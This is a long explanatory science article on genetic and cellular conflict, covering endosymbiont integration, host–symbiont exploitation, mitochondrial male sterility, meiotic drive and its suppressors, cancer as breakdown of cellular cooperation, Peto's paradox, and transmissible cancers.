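Johnston (2024) tested a statistical version of the first explanation in *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model*. An earlier model had used a protein's hydrophobicity and a measure of how readily its building blocks give up protons. When fitted to mitochondria, the model also predicted which genes chloroplasts keep, and vice versa. Johnston compared seven more endosymbionts with free-living relatives on both measures, and 13 of the 14 comparisons went the way the model predicts. If each comparison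 were a coin toss, a result this strong would occur about once in 1,100 tries. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, and Johnston says the question remains open. The earlier model also gave some weight to how central a protein is to its complex, which fits Allen's theory, so both explanations may be partly right.

### Four stages of integration

Mitochondria are too old to show how integration began, but younger partnerships give some idea. The table compares four cases, and the figures for the three natural ones come mostly from Sørensen and colleagues.

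| | Implanted bacterium | Nitroplast | Chromatophore | Mitochondrion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time together | Ten rounds of spores | About 91 million years | 90–140 million years | Over 1.5 billion years |
| Its own DNA | Unchanged | 1.4 million letters | 1 million letters | Genes for at most 66 proteins |
| Host proteins imported | None reported | Over 350 | Hundreds | Most of its proteins |
| Genes moved to the nucleus | None reported | None found | About 40–60 | Hundreds |
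| Can the host do without it? | Yes | Yes, if it has other nitrogen | No | Almost never |

Giger, Ernst and colleagues created the youngest partnership in a laboratory. Some strains of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* carry the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* and cannot make spores without it, while other strains have no endosymbiont. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, the researchers injected bacteria into a strain that normally has none, through a microscopic hollow needle at up to 6.5 times atmospheric pressure.

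The researchers first tried the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. It multiplied quickly and formed clumps, and the fungus built walls around them. A test that could detect one carrier in a million spores found no *E. coli*. *M. rhizoxinica* spread through the fungus without provoking this response and got into a few of the spores. But only 6.3 percent of the spores that carried it germinated, compared with 63 percent of those without it.

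The bacteria glowed under laser light, so the researchers could pick out the spores that contained them and grow only those. After ten rounds, spores with the bacteria germinated as often as other spores, at about 75 percent. The share of all spores that both carried the bacteria and germinated rose from 0.0006 percent to an average of 14 percent.

Only the fungus adapted; the researchers found new mutations in it but none in the bacteria. When they injected the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88 percent of the spores carrying bacteria germinated, compared with 39 percent for the original pair. The evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria, which had been associated with better germination in the original pair. Some of the harm from carrying bacteria remained. Over about a month in storage, germination among spores with bacteria fell from more than 50 percent to below 5 percent,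 while spores without bacteria kept well.

In the experiment, the two species adapted to each other but did not come to depend on each other, contrary to the report in Quanta Magazine's *Scientists Re-Create the Microbial Dance That Sparked Complex Life* that they soon couldn't live without each other. When the researchers stopped picking out spores that carried bacteria, the original pairing all but vanished in one round and the evolved one in four or five, because spores without bacteria outcompeted the rest. The bacterium made its usual toxin in the new host. In nature this toxin protects the fungus from predators, but the laboratory had none, so only the researchers' sorting favored keeping the bacterium.

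The nitroplast is far more integrated. It lives in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* and turns nitrogen gas into a form that the alga can use. Each alga has one, which divides in step with it. The nitroplast has lost its genes for fixing carbon and for the usual kind of photosynthesis, and it imports hundreds of host-made proteins, some of which fill gaps in its chemistry. In *Living together*, Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026) accept it as a true organelle. The alga can lose its nitroplast and carry on when researchers add nitrogen compounds to the water, but the nitroplast almost certainly could not live without the alga.

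In the amoeba *Paulinella*, neither partner can survive alone. Its photosynthetic organelle, the chromatophore, descends from a cyanobacterium, but not the one that became the chloroplast. The chromatophore has lost about two-thirds of its genes. Most of the proteins that make up for the loss are the host's own, and few come from transferred genes. Gabr, Stephens and Bhattacharya (2022) argue in *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* that random losses at key steps may be enough to give the host control. For example, the chromatophore has lost most of the genes for making a basic component of DNA, while the host's nucleus has the full set. Gabr and colleagues speculate that the host may therefore be able to limit how fast the chromatophore copies its DNA and divides.

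Time alone does not produce an organelle. *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for more than 100 million years, longer than the nitroplast has existed, but researchers have found no large-scale import of proteins into it. A host can also lose its mitochondria, the product of the oldest such union. The gut microbe *Monocercomonoides* has lost them completely, apparently after bacterial genes took over their one remaining essential function.

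### Who gains from endosymbiosis

The biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in a 2017 essay that endosymbiosis, which textbooks often describe as mutually beneficial, is closer to a power struggle that the host usually wins. Most evidence of benefit concerns the host, and biologists have rarely checked whether the endosymbiont does better than it would alone. The endosymbiont's genes decay, it cannot easily leave, and the host may eventually replace it. In cereal weevils, for example, a new bacterium replaced the ancient endosymbiont *Nardonella* about 20 million years ago.

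A direct test needs partners that can also live apart. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) grew such a pair together and separately at several light levels. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* carries *Chlorella* algae, gives them nitrogen, and gets sugar in return.

Carrying algae harmed the paramecia in the dark and helped them in bright light. With little food and the brightest light, paramecia with algae grew five times as fast as those without. The algae showed the reverse pattern, and no condition benefited both partners. Free algae became more abundant as the light increased, but the number inside each paramecium was lowest in the brightest light, where each alga makes more sugar and the host needs fewer. The algae inside also photosynthesized less efficiently, which suggests they were short of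 nitrogen. Some algae escaped and lived freely, but only at light levels where the host gained nothing from them.

This is good evidence of exploitation under those conditions, but the experiment left out some dangers of living alone. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that predators or parasites might make life inside a paramecium worthwhile for the algae. Viruses that kill *Chlorella*, for instance, cannot reach algae inside a healthy host.

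An exploitative relationship can also become mutually beneficial. *Modeling endosymbioses* cites a pair of organisms whose relationship changed this way while researchers grew them together for five years. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) suggest in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* that this may be common, with the host exploiting its partner at first and mutual benefits evolving later. The endosymbiont can also be the exploiter. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) write in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that new endosymbionts of insects and their relatives tend to be parasites, and that vertical transmission then favors a shift toward mutual benefit.

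The endosymbiont may sometimes remain the exploiter. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) model partners that cannot live apart, and find that selection usually favors endosymbionts that take more from the host. The effect is strongest when each host cell contains many endosymbionts, because they compete with one another. The host also evolves to take more, often leading to a stalemate.

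Part of this dispute depends on what "benefit" is measured against. A chromatophore benefits from staying in its amoeba because it would die outside, but this doesn't show whether its ancestors gained by entering or would have left more descendants in open water. Nobody can now make that comparison for mitochondria. The claim that hosts always exploit their endosymbionts therefore goes beyond the evidence. So does the claim that a partnership must be good for both sides because it has lasted, since it may have lasted because one side can no longer leave.

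### Conflict inside the merged cell

Conflict can continue even when neither partner can leave. A cell contains many mitochondria, each with its own DNA, and a mutant that copies itself faster than the others can spread even if it produces less energy. This is a danger when both parents pass on their mitochondria, as in baker's yeast. Some yeast mutants have badly damaged mitochondrial DNA that still outcompetes normal DNA. When the most extreme of these mutants mate with healthy yeast, nearly all the offspring are unable to use oxygen for energy.

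Most animals and plants avoid this because only the mother passes on mitochondria. A harmful mutant then stays in the family where it arose, and that family does badly. The single-cell bottleneck protects bodies in much the same way.

But inheritance through mothers creates a different conflict, because mitochondria in males have no descendants. Suppose that each plant in a species whose flowers make both seeds and pollen produces 100 seeds and, on average, fathers another 100 through its pollen. A mitochondrial mutation stops a plant from making pollen, and the saved resources let it produce 110 seeds. The mutation spreads because mitochondria are inherited only through seeds, and the plant now makes 10 more of them. A nuclear gene with the same effect would disappear, because nuclear genes are inherited through both seeds and pollen, and the plant would have only 110 offspring instead of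 200.

Mitochondrial genes that cause male sterility are known in more than 100 plant species. As these genes spread, pollen becomes scarce, and any plant that can still make it fathers many more seeds. If 90 of every 100 plants in the example are male-sterile, the population produces 90 × 110 + 10 × 100 = 10,900 seeds, and the other ten plants father 1,090 each. A plant with a nuclear gene that restores pollen then produces 10 fewer seeds itself but fathers about 1,090. Such restorer genes have evolved many times. Most encode proteins that enter the mitochondria and block or destroy the sterility gene's product, so the nucleus can also use imported host proteins to suppress mitochondrial genes.

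Plant breeders use both kinds of gene. A male-sterile maize plant cannot fertilize itself, so breeders can use it to produce hybrid seed without removing its pollen-bearing tassels. By 1970, about 85 percent of the maize in the United States carried the same mitochondrial sterility gene. The gene's protein also made the plants vulnerable to a fungal toxin, and that year a leaf blight epidemic destroyed roughly 15 percent of the crop.

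A restorer gene can become so common in the wild that every plant makes pollen and the conflict is invisible. The conflict can reappear when two populations interbreed and some offspring inherit the sterility gene without its restorer. In monkeyflowers, for example, some crosses between two species produce hybrids that cannot make working pollen, although both parent species can.

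## Fair meiosis and the suppression of selfish genes

The genes in a cell's nucleus have less reason for conflict with one another than with mitochondrial genes, because nearly all of them reach the next generation by the same route and with the same probability. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. *Meiosis*, the cell division that produces gametes (eggs and sperm), gives each gamete one of the two copies, chosen at random with equal probability.

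If a mouse has ten offspring, fair meiosis passes any one gene copy to five of them on average. A mutation in that copy cannot raise its share above half, but if it helps the mouse have twelve offspring, it reaches six on average. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, describes this as perhaps the first case in which biologists saw that parts can gain only through the whole once they can no longer compete with one another. Frank likens it to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Unlike the cells of a body, the two copies of a gene need not be related, so their common interest comes from their equal chance of being passed on.

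### Genes that bias the draw

In *meiotic drive*, a gene copy called a driver gets into more than half of the successful gametes. Many drivers act during or after meiosis by disabling the gametes that lack them.

The *t*-haplotype of house mice is a large block of genes on chromosome 17 that is inherited as a unit. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a male with one *t* chromosome and one normal one passes the *t* to 90 to 100 percent of his offspring. Early in sperm development, genes in the block make products that later impair the swimming of all his sperm, apparently by disturbing an enzyme that controls the tail. The sperm with the *t* chromosome then make a resistant version of the enzyme, which partly restores their swimming but stays inside them, so the normal sperm remain impaired.

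Segregation Distorter, or *SD*, kills rival sperm in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Its main component is a faulty duplicate of a gene that helps move material in and out of the nucleus. The duplicate destroys developing sperm whose chromosome carries more than about 100 repeats of a DNA sequence called *Responder*. *SD* chromosomes have too few repeats to be vulnerable. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) found that males with a strong *SD* chromosome and no genes to counter it passed that chromosome to all their offspring.

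Chromosomes normally exchange pieces during meiosis. For a driver of this kind, an exchange could put the killer gene and its target on the same chromosome, which would then destroy itself. Both *SD* and the *t*-haplotype have inversions, stretches of DNA that have flipped and can no longer exchange pieces with a normal chromosome. The inversions keep the driver's parts together but make it harder for natural selection to remove harmful mutations from the inverted DNA. Mice with two *t* chromosomes die before birth or are sterile, depending on the variant.

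### How much harm a driver can do

Consider a driver that kills every embryo with two copies and does no harm in a single dose. Suppose that carriers of both sexes pass it on with probability *k*. If a fraction *p* of all gametes carry the driver, then *p*² of the fertilized eggs get two copies and die. Another 2*p*(1 − *p*) get one copy and grow into carriers, and the rest get none. The driver's share of the next generation's gametes is therefore

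*p*′ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*k* / (1 − *p*²) = 2*pk* / (1 + *p*)

This share stops changing when 1 + *p* = 2*k*, or *p* = 2*k* − 1. If meiosis is fair, *k* is 0.5 and the driver disappears. If *k* is 0.9, the driver settles at 0.8, and 0.8² or 64 percent of fertilized eggs die. Of every 100 eggs, 64 die, 32 become carriers and 4 are free of the driver. The 32 carriers put the driver into 90 percent of their gametes, which is 28.8 parts out of 36, or 80 percent again. The population can stay at this level indefinitely, unless the deaths drive it extinct. (A more general formula in Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, covers drivers that are harmful but not lethal in double dose.)

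The *t*-haplotype does less damage because, as the biologist Robert Trivers notes, it drives only in males. If males pass it on with probability 0.9 and females with probability 0.5, the same reasoning gives a death rate of 20 percent, and two-thirds of the surviving adults are carriers. Carriers are rarer in wild populations, where between none and about 30 percent of mice have the *t*-haplotype, and *SD* also stays below 10 percent. *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter* describes many drivers as much rarer than simple models predict.

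A driver on a sex chromosome can threaten a population. If an X chromosome kills all the sperm that carry a Y, its male carriers have only daughters. *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* (2025) notes that early models predicted such drivers would spread until there were too few matings for the population to survive. Most species with these drivers have evidently not died out, so something must limit the drivers' spread.

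### Leigh's parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed in a 1971 book, *Adaptation and Diversity*, that the rest of the genome keeps drivers in check. Genes close together on a chromosome are linked, meaning that they usually enter the same gamete, while genes on different chromosomes are unlinked and enter gametes independently. An unlinked gene gets no share of the driver's extra transmission, but it loses copies when the driver kills or weakens offspring. A mutation that suppresses the driver should therefore spread, and it could arise at any of thousands of places in the genome. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose majority prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the common expense.

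The worked example shows how much a suppressor can gain. Suppose one carrier has a mutation on another chromosome that makes its meiosis fair again. Its mates' gametes still carry the driver 80 percent of the time. The table covers 100 of the carrier's fertilized eggs.

| | Driver active | Driver suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring that die | 72 | 40 |
| Survivors with this parent's driver | 18 | 10 |
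| Survivors with this parent's normal copy | 10 | 50 |
| Survivors with any one of this parent's unlinked gene copies | 14 | 30 |

Suppression reduces the number of surviving copies of the driver by almost half and more than doubles the number of copies of the suppressor. Individuals with the suppressor are also less likely to carry the driver, so they continue to have healthier offspring in later generations.

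Linked genes complicate the argument. A gene next to the normal copy loses along with it whenever the driver wins, so selection favors suppressing the driver even more strongly at that gene. A gene next to the driver gains by strengthening it, and researchers know of at least three such enhancers on *SD* chromosomes. In Veller's model, a suppressor at one unlinked position is about 2(2*k* − 1) times as likely to become established as one right beside the driver. That makes it 1.6 times as likely for a strong driver (*k* = 0.9), but only a tenth as likely for a weak one (*k* = 0.525).

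Unlinked genes can still be the likelier source of suppression because there are more of them. If all chromosomes are the same size and never exchange pieces, this requires at least two chromosomes when *k* is 0.9 and at least twelve when *k* is 0.525. Veller concludes that when drive is weak, the driver's own neighbours, the "party" rather than the parliament, will often restore fairness. The outcome for the organism is much the same, but Leigh's majority is less responsible for it.

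### When suppression pays

The suppressor in the table had no drawbacks, but a real one may use energy or interfere with other genes. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) includes such drawbacks in a model of "trait distorters", genes that spread by altering some trait of the organism, such as its ratio of sons to daughters. In the model, a stronger distorter gets into a larger share of its bearer's offspring, but the bearer has fewer offspring.

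A distorter spreads at first if its extra transmission outweighs the offspring its carriers lose. A suppressor then spreads if it reduces offspring by less than the distorter does. Suppose that suppression reduces an organism's offspring by 1 percent. A distorter that reduces them by 0.5 percent will remain, but one that reduces them by 10 percent gives suppressors an advantage and eventually disappears. In general, stronger distorters also disappear faster. The harm from suppression therefore sets a rough limit on how much lasting harm a distorter can do. Scott and West expect suppression to do little harm, because a suppressor can work by destroying the RNA copies from which a cell would make the selfish gene's protein.

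Scott and West next let the distorters evolve. Stronger variants replaced weaker ones because they were passed to more offspring, until the distortion did enough harm for a suppressor to spread. By favoring stronger distorters, selection thus tended to lead to their elimination.

New distorters keep arising, and each does some harm before a suppressor appears. Let θ be the fraction of genes that would benefit from a distortion, and suppose that distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene. Over long periods, the average distortion is about θ/(1 − θ) of its full strength, provided that selection favors suppressors and new distorters are rare enough not to overlap. In women, for example, the X chromosomes and the mitochondria would both benefit from extra daughters. Together they hold about 4 percent of the genes, so the average distortion would be about 4 percent of the maximum.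 For the Y chromosome of a fruit fly, it would be about 0.1 percent. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate speeds up distorters and suppressors equally, so neither changes the average. The majority wins in this model because it has more genes in which a useful mutation can occur.

This result follows partly from how Scott and West define the individual's interest, which is whatever most of its genes would favour. Under that definition, the selfish group can never be more than half the genome. As the group approaches half, the formula approaches full distortion, and the majority has no real advantage.

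The model also leaves out drivers such as *SD*, which gain by killing rival sperm and need not change any trait of the organism. It does apply to drivers on the X chromosome, since these alter the sex ratio, and the evidence for them is encouraging. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression. Flies of this species and one other evolved suppression when researchers kept them with an X-linked driver. A suppressor of another kind of sex-ratio distorter went from rare to universal in about five generations.

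### Drivers with and without suppressors

*Drosophila simulans* also provides one of the best-understood suppressors, a gene called *Nmy*. It silences *Dox*, a gene on the X chromosome that disables sperm carrying a Y. When *Dox* is not silenced, more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters, but biologists rarely see this. *Nmy*, which lies on another chromosome, is a rearranged copy of *Dox*. The cell cuts *Nmy* RNA into small pieces that match *Dox* RNA and lead to its destruction. Presgraves and colleagues describe similar cases in maize and yeast, where copies of a driver have become defences against it.

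Chang and colleagues investigated why *SD* is rare, using 90 inbred strains of flies from North Carolina. A population could resist *SD* by losing the repeated DNA that it targets, but only two strains seemed to have done so. Of the other 88, 74 reduced the transmission of *SD* from 100 percent to below 90 percent. There were several different suppressors, located on the X chromosome and on non-sex chromosomes. Males carrying *SD* had an average of 225 offspring with one strong X-linked suppressor and 104 without it. This difference directly measures the advantage that Leigh's argument requires, although the suppressor here rescues sperm, whereas the one in the table rescued embryos.

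Some of these suppressors may have spread for reasons other than *SD*, since they are also common in a Texas population without it. A suppressor also may not work against every version of the driver. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (2026) reports that *SD* chromosomes differ in how they act, and describes an arms race in which drivers evolve ways around the suppressors.

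The *t*-haplotype is harder for Leigh to explain. Despite extensive searches, Presgraves and colleagues know of no established suppressor for it or for an X-linked driver in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Both drivers are ancient, so a suppressor mutation has had plenty of time to occur. Presgraves and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

The way such drivers work may make them harder to suppress. Many make a poison that reaches all the gametes and an antidote that protects only the gametes carrying the driver. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, point out that a mutation that blocks only the antidote cannot succeed, because the gametes carrying the driver would then die of the poison too. A suppressor has to block the poison, whether or not it also blocks the antidote, so fewer mutations would work.

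Losing offspring may also reduce a parent's reproductive success less than it seems to. Schenkel, Patten and Ågren (2026) argue that mating habits, population structure and "reproductive compensation", in which surviving offspring make up for lost ones, can reduce the fitness losses that normally limit selfish genes. If a mouse can raise only six pups, and the loss of some embryos leaves more room or milk for the others, she may raise six whether or not a driver kills part of the litter. An unlinked suppressor would then gain much less than in the table. This could help explain the missing suppressor in mice, though nobody has shown that it does.

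Besides suppression, the harm a driver does to its carriers can limit its spread. Maize carriers of *Ab10*, a variant of chromosome 10, pass it through the egg to 70 to 83 percent of their offspring. But plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and poorer pollen, which helps to keep the variant down to about 6 percent of maize lines. Other drivers, the *wtf* genes of fission yeasts, kill spores that lack them. These genes have existed for more than 100 million years, partly because they can copy themselves to new places in the genome and start driving again.

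These examples may not be typical, because biologists most easily notice drivers that distort the sex ratio or lie near a gene with a visible effect. A driver that is fully suppressed or universal in its species usually shows up only in crosses with another population, as with the hidden male-sterility genes of monkeyflowers. McCormick and Barbash (2026), in *A method to screen for meiotic drive using embryonic markers*, look for drivers in fly embryos, since a biased count of adults might only mean that some offspring died young. Wider searches of this sort could find more drivers that Leigh's majority has suppressed, as well as more that it has failed to suppress.

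### Who enforces the rule

Meiosis gives each copy of most genes an even chance of being passed on, but this fairness sometimes has to be enforced. In male mice that carry one *t* chromosome, it fails on chromosome 17, and nothing is known to restore it. In *Drosophila simulans*, the X and Y chromosomes are passed on equally only because the gene *Nmy* silences the gene *Dox*. Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, in which the parties would do best under different outcomes, from actual conflict, in which they act on that difference. *Nmy* prevents the actual conflict, but the potential conflict remains.

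The machinery of meiosis can also make cheating harder. Female meiosis is especially open to drive because only one of its four products becomes an egg, and chromosomes can compete for that place through the centromere, the point where the cell's fibres attach to pull a chromosome to one side. In some species the attachment points are spread along the whole chromosome. Presgraves and colleagues suggest that this may have evolved as a defence, since no single point can then bias the result. Brandvain and Coop, in *Sperm should evolve to make female meiosis fair*, argue that sperm may also help suppress drive, because their genes cannot gain from a contest among the mother's chromosomes but share the damage if a harmful driver wins.

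These enforcers evolve without foresight. Frank warns that it can be misleading to speak of genes' "interests" here, since a suppressor spreads because its bearers immediately suffer less of the driver's harm. Any benefit to the species comes later. Among people, enforcement is often weak because punishing a cheat burdens the punisher but benefits everyone. A suppressor largely avoids this problem because many of the offspring it saves inherit it.

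Frank also modelled when policing evolves. Individuals in the model can stop others in their group from competing, but doing so lowers their own fitness by an amount set by *c*. Policing starts to spread when relatedness within the group is below 1 − *c*, or below 0.9 if *c* is 0.1. Closer relatives already restrain themselves, so they gain too little from policing to make up for the lost fitness. Policing should therefore matter more among the rival gene copies of a genome than among the nearly identical cells of a body.

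Without foresight, enforcement can only respond to selfish genes that have already appeared. In Scott and West's main model, a suppressor has no advantage once its distorter has disappeared, so nothing maintains it in case the distorter returns. A new distorter can also spread for a long time before a mutation that suppresses it occurs.

Leigh thought that selection between species helped to fill this gap. Lineages whose meiosis was harder to bias would have lasted longer and split into more species, which could favour resistance even to drivers that had not yet arisen. Leigh also suggested that most ways to bias meiosis have already arisen and been suppressed, and cited how hard it is to breed animals for a changed sex ratio. That may be true of the sex ratio, but biologists have now found drivers in nearly every major group of plants, animals and fungi that they have studied closely, so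 many ways to bias meiosis evidently remain.

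## Cancer and transmissible tumours: cells that break away from the body

The cells of a body start out genetically identical, with no conflicting interests, but they don't stay identical. Animals therefore need constant defences against their own cells.

Cells occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA to divide. Most errors either harm the cell or have no effect, but a few make it divide when it should not. Selection then works inside the body much as it does among free-living microbes, and lines of cells that leave more daughters become more common. In a tissue that renews itself, each cell leaves an average of one replacement per round of division. A mutant line whose cells leave an average of 1.01 will grow from one cell to about 21,000, on average, over 1,000 rounds.

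This growth matters because one mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer. Most adult cancers need five or six, according to the biologist Vincent Lynch's *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (2025). If each mutant cell has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring the next mutation, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one of 21,000 will acquire it, and its descendants can then multiply in turn. The single-cell bottleneck usually keeps such mutations out of the next generation, but it doesn't protect the body in which they arise.

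Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, think that this account leaves too much out. Many of the gene networks that drive cell division also restrain it, so a cell with one cancer-promoting mutation may gain no advantage. Cancer cells also seem to reuse programmes that the body already has. Embryonic cells, for example, can detach from their neighbours and migrate, and in some models tumour cells can do the same without new mutations. The surrounding tissue may also determine whether a mutant cell can grow. These are good reasons not to treat cancer as merely an accumulation of mutations. They don't rule out selection, though, and Bertolaso and Dieli cite evidence that it favours some cancer-promoting mutations even in normal tissue.

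### What cancer breaks, and what holds it back

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five kinds of cooperation that a complex body depends on. Cancer can disrupt all five, and animals have defences that protect each one.

| What cells normally do | What cancer cells do | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Divide without limit | Overlapping checks on division; cells that divide too much shut down or die |
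| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive | Programmed cell death, which infection, malformation or runaway growth can set off |
| Specialize | Form disorganized, unspecialized masses | Control of specialization, which leaves few cells able to keep dividing |
| Share food and oxygen | Draw in new blood vessels and burn fuel wastefully | Control of blood vessel growth and metabolism |
| Maintain the material around them | Dissolve it and invade other tissues | Membranes between tissues, signals that keep cells in place, and immune cells that remove abnormal ones |

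Aktipis and colleagues use "cheating" to mean only that a cell breaks the shared rules in a way that gives it an advantage over other cells. They don't suggest that cancer is an evolved strategy. A tumour often breaks several rules at once. In some earthworms, for instance, muscle tumours became filled with blood vessels, pushed through the muscle fibres and destroyed the surrounding tissue.

Complex bodies have evolved at least seven times, in animals, fungi, plants and several groups of algae. Aktipis and colleagues found failures of cell specialization, which the standard list of cancer's "hallmarks" omits, in every form of multicellular life. Some of the evidence is weak. For example, the case for cancer in starfish and their relatives depends on a few old reports, some of which biologists dispute.

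The defences overlap, so a cell has to get past several of them before it becomes dangerous. A human body has trillions of cells that could start a cancer, but as Bertolaso and Dieli point out, the average person gets cancer less than once in a lifetime. The immune system is less reliable than it appears in the table, because cancer cells still resemble the healthy cells they came from and tumours often grow faster in the inflammation that an immune response causes.

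In advanced cancers, the cells may start to cooperate again, this time with one another. Aktipis suggests in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that clusters whose cells share growth signals could outcompete those whose cells don't. Some cells might stop dividing and support their relatives, as the cells of a body do. This is still a hypothesis, but it follows from Hamilton's rule, since neighbouring tumour cells are often close kin.

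### Peto's paradox

If any cell can start a cancer, an animal with more cells should get more of it. Within a species this is true, and taller people do get more cancer than shorter ones. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that the pattern seems to fail between species. In the simplified formula that Lynch gives, an animal's relative risk is

*K* ≈ *D* × *t*⁶

where *D* is body size and *t* is lifespan. The sixth power reflects the number of mutations that a typical cancer needs. Doubling an animal's size doubles its risk, but doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 64. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. By this formula, human risk should be 1,000 × 30⁶, or roughly 700 billion times that of a mouse, and it is nowhere near that.

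Lynch also compares the elephant with its closest living relative, the rock hyrax, which weighs 3.6 kg. The elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much, and its longer life should multiply the risk by about another 1,000. But pathologists have found cancer in about 4.5 percent of both species. If the formula is right, elephants must be about 1.4 million times better at preventing cancer, relative to their size and lifespan. (Lynch's own figure is about ten times higher, apparently because of a misplaced digit.)

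Part of the explanation is probably *TP53*, a gene whose protein stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them self-destruct. Elephants have about 20 copies of it. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* (2025) compared elephant and human cells after damage that links the two strands of DNA together. The results suggest that elephant cells die more readily and also halt division strongly, which gives them time to repair the damage. The researchers say it isn't yet clear whether this holds for elephant cells in general.

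Other animals have different defences. Dujon, Biro and colleagues note in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025) that the body cells of rodents heavier than 10 kg suppress telomerase, an enzyme that lets cells keep dividing. Bats have strong immune systems, and naked mole rat cells stop dividing unusually quickly when they touch one another.

In 2025 biologists argued over whether Peto's paradox exists. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed autopsy records for 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Earlier studies had mostly compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species, which is unreliable when a species has only a few records. Butler and colleagues modelled the number of cases instead and found that larger species do get more cancer.

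Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto never claimed there was no increase, and that the puzzle was why the increase is so much smaller than expected from the number of cells. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same objection. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), by Compton's own group, had already found a rise with body size in 16,049 autopsies of 292 species. The median rate of malignant tumours across those species was only 3.2 percent, according to AACR's *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*. So the dispute is mostly about what to call the paradox, and Compton and colleagues seem right that the smaller-than-expected increase is what made it interesting.

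Butler and colleagues also looked for signs that larger animals had evolved better defences. They found less cancer, for a given body size, in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly. This history was associated with a 56 percent reduction in predicted cancer in the Asian elephant, to the rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size, but only a 12 percent reduction in the long-haired fruit bat. Compton and colleagues point out that the measure counts rapid shrinking as well as rapid growth, and that a lineage that grew quickly might for a while lack defences suited to its new size. The result is therefore weaker evidence of evolved defences than the elephant's extra genes are.

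The underlying data are also poor. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several sets of records and found that larger mammals had malignant tumours somewhat more often but died of cancer slightly less often. They then shuffled the numbers of autopsies among species to test how much the results depended on sampling. In the larger dataset of mammals, the link between size and malignancy remained significant in 42 of 50 trials. Most species have few autopsies, and nearly all the animals lived in zoos, where diet, exercise and exposure to disease differ from those in the wild. Published estimates of the malignancy rate in Asian elephants range from 0.4 to 14.6 percent.

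Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved, but they too expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict. A rise of a few percentage points is tiny compared with the thousandfold or millionfold differences in the formula. Unless the formula is badly wrong, defences against cancer must have improved almost as fast as bodies grew.

Selection has not eliminated cancer, partly because defences against it take energy that an animal could use for growth or reproduction. Selection for these defences also weakens with age, because a tumour that kills an animal after it has stopped breeding usually has little effect on how many descendants it leaves.

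### Tumours that outlive their hosts

Almost every cancer dies with the animal in which it began. In Gavi's *Dogs, devils, clams and catfish* (2026), a reprinted Knowable Magazine article, the ecologist Joel Brown compares a body to a planet and says that most cancers "die with their planet". A few cancers have spread to other animals and outlived the first one by decades or millennia. In these *transmissible cancers*, the living tumour cells are the infection. In human cervical cancer, by contrast, a virus spreads between people and each patient's own cells become cancerous.

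To spread this way, a tumour's cells must reach another animal and survive its immune system, which normally destroys foreign cells. That is why organ transplant recipients need drugs that suppress immunity. Cancer has occasionally passed between people through transplants, pregnancy or surgical accidents. The geneticist Elizabeth Murchison told Science Media Centre Spain, in *A transmissible melanoma-type cancer has been discovered in fish*, that such cancers almost never spread beyond the second person.

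| Tumour | Origin | How it spreads | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine venereal tumour | One dog, 4,000–8,500 years ago | Mainly mating | Usually shrinks after three to nine months |
| First devil facial tumour | One female devil, in the 1980s | Biting | Main cause of population crashes of up to 80 percent |
| Second devil facial tumour | One male devil; first detected in 2014 | Biting | Confined so far to southeastern Tasmania |
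| Shellfish leukaemias | At least ten animals; the soft-shell clam's is probably over 200 years old | Seawater | More than 90 percent of clams infected in some outbreaks |
| Catfish melanoma | Unknown | Perhaps contact during spawning | Many fish live for years; effect on populations unknown |

The dog tumour grows on the genitals and occurs in at least 90 countries. Vets knew in the 19th century that it spread through mating, but many researchers suspected a virus. In 2006, researchers examined the tumours' DNA and found that it matched other tumours rather than the dogs they were growing on. If a virus had been responsible, each tumour would have carried a mutated version of its host's genes. An earlier estimate put the founder about 11,000 years ago, but *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives the more recent range in the table. It also describes the tumour as generally not fatal.

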